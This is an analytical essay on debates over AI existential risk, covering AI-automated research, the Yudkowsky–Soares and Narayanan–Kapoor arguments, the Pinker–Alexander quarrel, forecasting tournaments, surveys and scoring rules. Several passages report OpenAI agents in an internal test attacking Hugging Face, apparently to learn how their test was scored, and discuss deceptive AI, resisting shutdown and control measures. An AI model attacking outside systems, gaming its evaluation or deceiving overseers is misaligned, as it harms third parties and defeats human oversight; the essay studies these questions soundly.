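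AI developers publish their own measures of automation. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

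These shares measure how much of the work is automated, not how much faster research becomes. If the 26 per cent used to take up 26 per cent of researchers' time and now took none, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Even with 80 per cent of the work automated in this way, research would be only five times as fast, because the remaining fifth would still take as long as before.

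The unautomated part may also be the hardest. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they suggest that writing the code is no longer the main obstacle. Nobody has yet shown an AI building a better successor by itself, which was the computer scientist Cal Newport's larger point in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* His narrower objection, that the best coding models struggled to produce much more than simple demonstrations, is out of date.

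Leading researchers now take that possibility seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) has 22 authors, including Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that, according to some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could be doing months-long research projects by mid-2028. Amodei has given self-improving AI as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow the industry down, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

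Some of these people have seen unpublished models, so their opinions deserve some weight. But those opinions are forecasts of what the loop will do, and Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure is still the most direct estimate of how strong it is now. Cunningham and colleagues also list what AI companies could publish to improve that estimate, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces and the split of research budgets between staff, data and computing power.

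### Two views of what powerful AI would do

Even an explosion in software quality would not by itself hurt anyone, so predicting catastrophe from it takes a further argument. The best-known one is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Soares. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone will die. They give no date, and argue that an outcome can be much easier to predict than the path to it, just as we know that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go.

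In the same year Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society a great deal over decades while people stayed in charge. They offer this as a description of AI today, a prediction about its near future and advice on how to treat it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies to any superintelligence, however slowly it arrives, so it doesn't require r to be above 1. A fast loop would mainly leave people less time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the speed of research matters less than people suppose, because after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products and customers have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Adoption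 is even slower where mistakes can kill people.

The slow adoption of new products is a good reply to forecasts in which AI gets its power from the jobs people give it, but it offers less protection against AI inside the company that builds it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, so the pace of customer adoption made no difference.

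The two sides also disagree about what AI would aim at. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, and nobody can read off from the numbers what it will pursue in a new situation. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar meant energy, after which people invented sweeteners that contain almost none. An AI that developers train to be helpful might similarly end up pursuing something that merely went along with helpfulness during training. Few such aims, they argue, would be best served by a world full of healthy people, and almost all would be easier to achieve with more resources. (Thorstad's criticism of the instrumental convergence thesis applies to this last step.)

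Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative. They argue that a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at small tasks first, so companies would be unlikely to trust it with important ones. But Yudkowsky and Soares are more worried about an AI that understands exactly what people want and behaves well until it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for and fix. Ordinary tests can't show whether a system is deceptive, because a deceptive system would behave as well in them as a safe one.

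METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. This looks like a small version of what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which training for a high score produces a system that pursues the score. But it is poor evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources or hide its aims for years.

Another objection is that machines can't want anything. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether Stockfish "wants" to win at chess, and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that their case only makes sense if AI becomes a being with real intentions, so whether it wants things affects what we should predict. Sienicki and Sienicki disagree, saying that a system can cause great harm without being conscious or hostile. Stockfish takes an undefended queen whether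 or not we say it wants to win. But it is a weak model for an AI that would resist being switched off, because Stockfish has never done so.

People might not be able to correct such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity gets only one attempt. Developers can learn from mistakes with weak AI because it can't stop them from fixing it, but their methods must then work the first time on AI that could stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach to repair once it is in space.

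Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control an AI without getting its aims right in advance, by restricting what it can access, monitoring it, building in automatic cut-offs and using other AI systems to defend against it. They also distinguish intelligence from power. People have become much more powerful over the centuries through tools and institutions, though their brains have hardly changed, and they can use AI as another tool.

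The journalist Jesse Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that in July OpenAI did not notice the attack until Hugging Face told it. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport attributes the attack to negligence and compares the test to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one finishes the course. If Newport is right, more careful companies could have prevented the attack. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a company in a race is the kind that would build superintelligence carelessly. People did discover and stop the attack, though, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

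Even if people lost control of AI, not everyone would necessarily die. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people live all over the world in very different conditions, and some might adapt after a disaster that destroyed most of civilisation. Anyone who forecasts extinction therefore also has to explain why the survivors would die. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would keep going until nobody could threaten it or compete with it for resources. They assume it would still be far more capable than the survivors.

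### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence is one quantity

That assumption was at the centre of a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), writing that such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

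Pinker first argues in the letter that these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist") that he also thinks the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate and assumes that an AI would pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else.

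Alexander replied that he needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He agreed that progress will level off eventually, but said nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below the human level. He compared Pinker's argument to a 2017 spoof claiming that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. It may be hard to say whether a short fat man is larger than a tall thin one, but a cruise ship is larger than both.

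Alexander also brought up Pinker's record. Both had taken part in an earlier round of the argument in 2022, described in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Pinker was more struck by GPT-3's blunders, and Alexander by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies were on a table after one was added to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and GPT-4 no longer made them. In 2023 Pinker still doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. IT之家 reports that he now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

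Alexander's evidence that intelligence behaves like one quantity is that models that are better at translation also tend to be better at poetry, forecasting and long tasks. He also cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the differences in AI test scores. This is good evidence that abilities have risen together so far, but it doesn't establish that they will continue to. Height and vocabulary also rise together among schoolchildren, because both increase with age, but children stop growing long before they stop learning words. Developers have been increasing model size and training data, and Alexander's forecast requires that whatever they do next keeps improving every ability that matters.

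Current systems are also still uneven. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can fail at problems for schoolchildren. Alexander answers that if AI keeps improving, it will eventually pass people even at what it does worst. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against concluding that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence because it makes a silly mistake, or that it has broad abilities because it produces a brilliant result in one field.

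Alexander seems to have the stronger argument about whether AI can surpass people in general, since his case requires only a machine that is better than people at enough things, not an all-knowing one. Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to answer, and it resembles an objection that Cunningham and colleagues build into their models. If research has to wait for experiments, a cleverer researcher helps less. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for AI that gets rapidly better at AI research without getting much better at other valuable work, which could not happen if intelligence were strictly one quantity.

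An AI that surpasses people on some scale of intelligence may still not be able to overpower them. The writer Richard Hanania, whose email exchange with Pinker appears in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, has argued that intelligence has diminishing returns. If so, an AI could be much smarter than any person but only a little more powerful. According to IT之家, Pinker does take some dangers of AI seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November, he again distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

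### The claim that divides them most

Almost everyone in these disputes now accepts that AI speeds up AI research. Their disagreement about whether this loop will sustain itself doesn't explain why their conclusions are so far apart. If r turned out to be 1.2, and the loop did sustain itself, Narayanan and Kapoor could still expect restrictions and monitoring to hold. If r turned out to be 0.8, and it didn't, Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect everyone to die once somebody built superintelligence. The aims of AI matter more, since an AI with harmless aims would need little correcting. But Narayanan and Kapoor's defences are meant to work even when an AI has the wrong aims, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think no defence would work against a superintelligence.

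Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether people can correct a dangerous system in time. The figures for Carlsmith's argument also support this. The product of his six probabilities is about 25 times the product of the superforecasters' median answers. The fifth premise, that the damage grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power, accounts for a factor of eight, and the other five together account for a factor of about three.

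The feedback loop affects how long people have to respond. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack began on 11 July and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days later. On the assumptions of the earlier table, the tenth doubling of software quality takes about 14 months if r is 0.8, about a month if r is 1.2, and about a day if r is 3.6. In the last case, by the end of a nine-day investigation, the system under investigation would be far less capable than its successors.

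## What surveys and forecasting tournaments measure

People who can't settle these disputes themselves often rely on other people's estimates, as Robins did when he gave superforecasters 60 per cent of the weight in his own estimate. Most of these estimates come from a handful of surveys and tournaments, and each depends on who answered and exactly what the organisers asked.

### The tournament of 2022

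From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions so that participants would mean the same thing by each term. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived, and "catastrophe" meant that at least a tenth of humanity died within a five-year period.

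The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote up the arguments on each side. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive explanations. On long-range questions, they also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay for accuracy. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts in the last row are the AI specialists.

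| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Individual forecasts differed far more than the medians did. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of all forecasts for extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

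Some of the sceptics' arguments relied on the strict meaning of "extinction". About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes with no contact with the outside world. An AI seeking power would have little reason to hunt them down. This is a good argument for a low probability of extinction, but it does not make an AI takeover of everyone else less likely.

In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by AI from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times, so the groups did not differ mainly about whether AGI would come.

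Hardly anyone changed their mind during the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants were good Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

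The format may also be partly to blame. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and wished for calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A few months before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term events that can stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

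### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

If people had failed to agree because they lacked time or didn't understand each other, a smaller and more intensive discussion should have helped. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes such a discussion, held over eight weeks in April and May 2023, between eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

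The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 per cent at the start to 0.12 per cent at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not the reason for the change.

The groups then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says the sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance and would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent if it happened.

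Those two answers also determine how far the sceptics should move if it doesn't happen. A consistent forecaster's probability today is the average of what it will be after each possible result, weighted by how likely the results are. If x is the sceptics' probability after a reassuring result, then

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

so x is about 0.09 per cent. The sceptics were therefore 99 per cent sure that the answer would leave them almost exactly where they were. Even the result that would surprise them most would leave their probability at a twentieth of the worried group's. Taking both groups together, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a gap of 22.7.

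The worried group most wanted evidence about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics most wanted evidence about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Short-term economic effects, which people often argue about, would have done little to change either group's views. Both groups expected to learn a good deal from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds.

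More of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95 per cent of economically relevant mental tasks. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included a collapse in population or wellbeing.

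So the sceptics also thought AI was a risk in the long run. If the annual risk were constant, a 30 per cent risk over a thousand years would come to about 2.7 per cent by 2100. Their forecast of 0.12 per cent is much lower, partly because it covers a narrower set of outcomes and perhaps also because they expected most of the danger to come later.

The remaining differences were predictable from earlier parts of the argument. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fate of large animals when humans arrived. The worried group also trusted arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's case well, but a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the worried group's own summary, that survival requires many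 things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission matters because much depends on whether one thinks survival or catastrophe requires more steps.

The project is better evidence about why people disagree than about what experts believe, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose the 22 participants for their disagreement. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped find the worried participants.

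### What the 2026 panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

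| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Anyone who wants a single figure has to say how likely each scenario is. With a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, and slow progress otherwise, the risk by 2100 is about 3.8 per cent. With an even chance of each it is 6 per cent. (This is only rough, because medians don't combine exactly and the panel has also considered a middle scenario.)

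The 23 per cent comes from an earlier LEAP report. The survey question asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the previous years. The report originally presented the figure as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030, an error titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

An example close to one of titotal's shows why this matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. She expects 85 per cent of the panel to recognise it if it comes, and 20 per cent to report it wrongly if it doesn't. Under the panel's scoring rule her best answer is the average share:

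0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

Another expert could give the same answer for a different reason, such as believing that the panel will split 35 to 65 whatever happens. The question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody knows which question people thought they were answering, so nobody can infer from their answers how likely they thought rapid progress was.

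The institute corrected the report. Its researchers defended asking about the panel's future verdict because they can score such a forecast in 2030, even if people are still arguing about whether progress was "really" rapid. They also said the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. titotal accepts both points but would have asked for the plain probability as well. This seems right, because readers want the plain probability and need it to combine the two columns of the table.

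LEAP's question about smaller disasters is easier to interpret. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

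In 2022 the superforecasters were much less worried than the experts about extinction by AI, and less worried than a sample of the public, whose median was 2 per cent. But in 2026 they gave the highest probability of any group to a disaster that kills 50 people. Superforecasters therefore give low figures for the very worst outcomes, for which they also have no base rate, but not for every danger from AI.

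### How the question changes the answer

The public's 2 per cent came from a survey of 912 college graduates that the tournament's organisers ran alongside it. The median answer for extinction from any cause was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, the organisers asked people from the same sample to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them ten examples. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

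| Event by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The typical graduate thought AI was 6,000 times as likely to cause extinction as lightning was to kill a given person when asked by the first method, and a hundred times less likely when asked by the second. No argument or piece of news in the debate has shifted anyone's estimate by nearly as much.

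The organisers introduced the odds format and the examples together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Examples that include lightning and presidents encourage people to give very small numbers, while a percentage format encourages whole numbers, so somebody who means "possible but extremely unlikely" may write 1 or 2. Neither answer is clearly the person's true belief, and many people may have had no definite belief until someone asked.

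No one knows whether experts are as suggestible. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to odds. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the estimates enormously. The superforecasters at least did not limit themselves to whole percentages, as their median estimate for extinction by AI by 2030 was one in a million. But the background material on AI that the organisers gave to participants listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 per cent. Anchors of this kind can lower estimates as well as raise them, and one participant suspected that people had also treated Ord's 10 per cent as the pessimists' position and been reluctant to go above it.

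Estimates also depend on how the event is worded. AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In both 2022 and 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, even though this event is narrower, since AI could also cause that outcome in other ways.

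Different people answered the two versions, so the results don't show that any individual was inconsistent. Chance might explain some of the difference, but the difference looks like the effect Tversky and Kahneman found with the invasion of Poland, where naming a cause made an outcome seem more likely.

"Disempowerment" also covers futures in which billions of people are alive but no longer in charge. The researchers' 5 per cent is therefore for a broader outcome than the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, and it has no deadline, whereas the superforecasters' estimate runs to 2100. Even with the same deadline, the superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent for AI killing nearly everyone and 2.13 per cent for AI killing a tenth of humanity.

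### Mean or median

Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Both figures summarise the same 1,321 answers, so a headline could accurately report either. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

The same gap between the median and the mean appears if nine imaginary researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is 16.4 per cent. Changing the last answer from 70 to 99 would raise the mean by more than three percentage points without changing the median.

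The median is the middle forecast. The mean is the right probability for somebody who thinks that one of the nine forecasts is correct but has no idea which. People who combine forecasts often prefer the geometric mean of the odds, because it gives the same result whether the forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are averaged. If two forecasters say 50 per cent and 1 per cent, and then learn something ten times as likely if the danger is real, the geometric mean of their odds gives about 50 per cent in either order. The mean of their probabilities gives about 50 per cent if they update first and about 77 per cent if their forecasts are averaged first.

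| Method | Average first, then update | Update first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | 77% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 50% | 50% |

A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are, and surveys of AI risk always contain some zeros. An analyst can replace the zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. Replacing the two zeros among the nine researchers' answers with 0.1 per cent gives a geometric mean of 3.4 per cent, while replacing them with 0.001 per cent gives 1.2 per cent.

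Averaging researchers' estimates doesn't remove the disagreement between them. Hanania reproduces a chart from a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the quartiles for the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1, 10 and 25 per cent. He concludes that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here. The median of 10 per cent is twice the AI Impacts figure for 2023, but the difference could come from a change in sample or wording rather than from growing worry among researchers.

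### Who is invited and who answers

Many critics suspect that worried people are more likely to take part in these surveys and tournaments. In the 2022 tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, has increasingly concentrated on AI as a threat to humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the movement in connection with the third AI Impacts survey, and cites critics who think its interest in speculative dangers distracts from the harm that AI already does.

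*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is an extreme case of a survey with a self-selected sample. It asked 89 people at a Harvard talk and discussion about Soares's book with Yudkowsky for the probability that AI will cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continues unimpeded. They were asked both before and after the event. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical even of Harvard, so their answers are little guide to what anyone else thinks.

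Larger surveys can have the same problem when their response rates are low. About 17 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2022 took part. If half of them put the risk at 5 per cent or more, they make up eight or nine of every hundred people invited, and the views of the 83 who did not respond are unknown.

If worried people are more likely to answer a survey, the effect on its result depends on whether it reports the mean or the median. In an invented example, a tenth of a field puts the risk at 30 per cent and the rest put it at 1 per cent, so the mean for the whole field is 3.9 per cent. If worried people are five times as likely to answer, they make up 36 per cent of the respondents, and the mean rises to 11.4 per cent. The median stays at 1 per cent, and would jump to 30 per cent only if worried people were more than nine times as likely to answer.

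Selection may also affect the sceptics. Superforecasters earned the title mainly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within two years, where forecasts of little change usually score well. They are also a fairly small group who have discussed forecasts with one another at length. Surveys of AI researchers have a different bias, because people who think AI will probably kill everyone have a good reason not to make a career of building it.

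A commenter on the tournament suggested that the experts who joined were also probably more open to strange ideas than most academics, since they had agreed to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers, whereas superforecasters do this sort of thing for fun. The commenter proposed inviting academics from unrelated fields to do the same work, which would help separate the effect of expertise from the effect of willingness to take part.

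The evidence that worried people were over-represented among the tournament's experts is more direct than the evidence about sceptics. But attendance at meetups doesn't show whether the meetups caused the worry, because some people adopt their friends' views, while others are convinced by an argument first and then look for people who take it seriously. Selection also doesn't explain all the concern, since the superforecasters, few of whom had any link to the movement, still put the chance of extinction from all causes this century at 1 per cent.

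LEAP tries to reduce the problem by recruiting people based on the positions they hold, such as professors at leading universities and technical staff at AI companies. They can still decline, and somebody has to decide which positions count. A better test would be to draw names at random from an agreed list of experts and pay them enough that nearly all of them answer.

### What 241 language models answered

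Surveying language models avoids the problem of people declining to take part. In November 2026 Kauk put the 2023 AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting. Their median answer was 10.0 per cent. The middle 90 per cent fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70 per cent. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88 per cent of their answers.

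Kauk writes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' later training. Models learn from much the same text, including the surveys described above, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If the answers were independent, the standard error of their mean would be 0.3 percentage points (the standard deviation of 4.6 divided by the square root of 241), but this figure probably overstates how precise the average is.

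Copying makes a large sample worth much less. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), all 241 would provide about as much information as two independent ones. Even that is too generous if the human writing they were trained on leans too far in one direction, because their errors then won't cancel out. The same formula applies to people, so a hundred experts who have all read Ord and Carlsmith count as fewer than a hundred independent sources.

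Two of Kauk's results don't look like simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, rising from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave nearly the same estimate but raised the upper end of their range. The higher figures from more capable models might reflect a better assessment of the danger, or just more recall of what worried people have published. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones without giving higher estimates, which could equally be because their training data included more of the same material. Kauk suggests testing this by training models without the published estimates and checking whether they still give about 10 per cent.

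## Whether track records can show who is right about rare disasters

Counting opinions can't show which ones to trust. Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions that somebody later checks, as superforecasters did. It is much less clear whether such a record shows how well they can forecast a disaster that may happen once or never.

### How scoring rules work

The most common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it rains (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it stays dry (0.7 squared). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

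The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecaster scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if it rains and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it doesn't. Here higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 70 per cent chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 if she says so, and a worse score of 0.30 if she claims to be certain of rain.

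The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules treat a missed disaster very differently. If a forecaster gives an event no chance and it happens, her Brier score for that question is 1, which barely affects her average over a few hundred good forecasts. Her logarithmic score is minus infinity, and so is her average, however good her later forecasts are.

Luck affects scores even on ordinary questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulates a contest of 100 questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 5 to 95 per cent. A player who knows all of these probabilities has an expected total Brier score of 16.75, but luck alone would put the total below 14.9 or above 18.6 about a third of the time. A rival who is wrong by ten percentage points on every question would still beat this player about one time in nine.

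### The forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that track records cannot show who is right about rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by AI a 1 per cent chance, another gives it one in a million, and the first has the better record. The first forecaster may be slightly more accurate about everyday events and still overestimate rare ones by a factor of 10,000.

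Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1 per cent. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G by the logarithmic score, and a trillion by the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

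F and G differ only on the one question in a hundred whose true probability is below 1 per cent. Averaged over all questions, F's expected lead in logarithmic score is about 0.000025 per forecast. For a 95 per cent chance of finishing ahead, F's expected lead must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores, which measures the luck involved. The number of questions is therefore

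N = 1.645² × variance / lead²

where the variance is that of the difference between their scores on a single question. If they answer different questions, the variance is 0.5 and N is about two billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure was a rough order of magnitude, and on their own assumptions it was too low.

But a tournament can ask both forecasters the same questions. They then give identical answers to 99 in every hundred, and luck affects their scores on those questions equally. The variance of the difference between their scores falls from 0.5 to about 0.000025, and N, the number of questions needed, falls to about 110,000. An organiser who asks only about events with true probabilities under 1 per cent needs roughly a hundredth as many.

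| What F and G answer | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| The same questions | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities under 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

A track record can therefore show that someone overestimates rare events, and gross overestimates take even fewer questions to detect. A forecaster might give 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about three of the events would happen, and there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none did. By the same reasoning, it takes about 3/p questions without a single event to cast serious doubt on a forecast of p, or 30,000 questions for a forecast of one in ten thousand.

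This helps the sceptics less than it might seem to, because lower probabilities are harder to test. A few hundred questions can show that a forecaster's 1 per cent estimates are too high, but checking estimates of one in a million would take millions of questions. LeCun's figure of under 0.01 per cent for extinction is therefore far harder to test this way than Hinton's 10 per cent.

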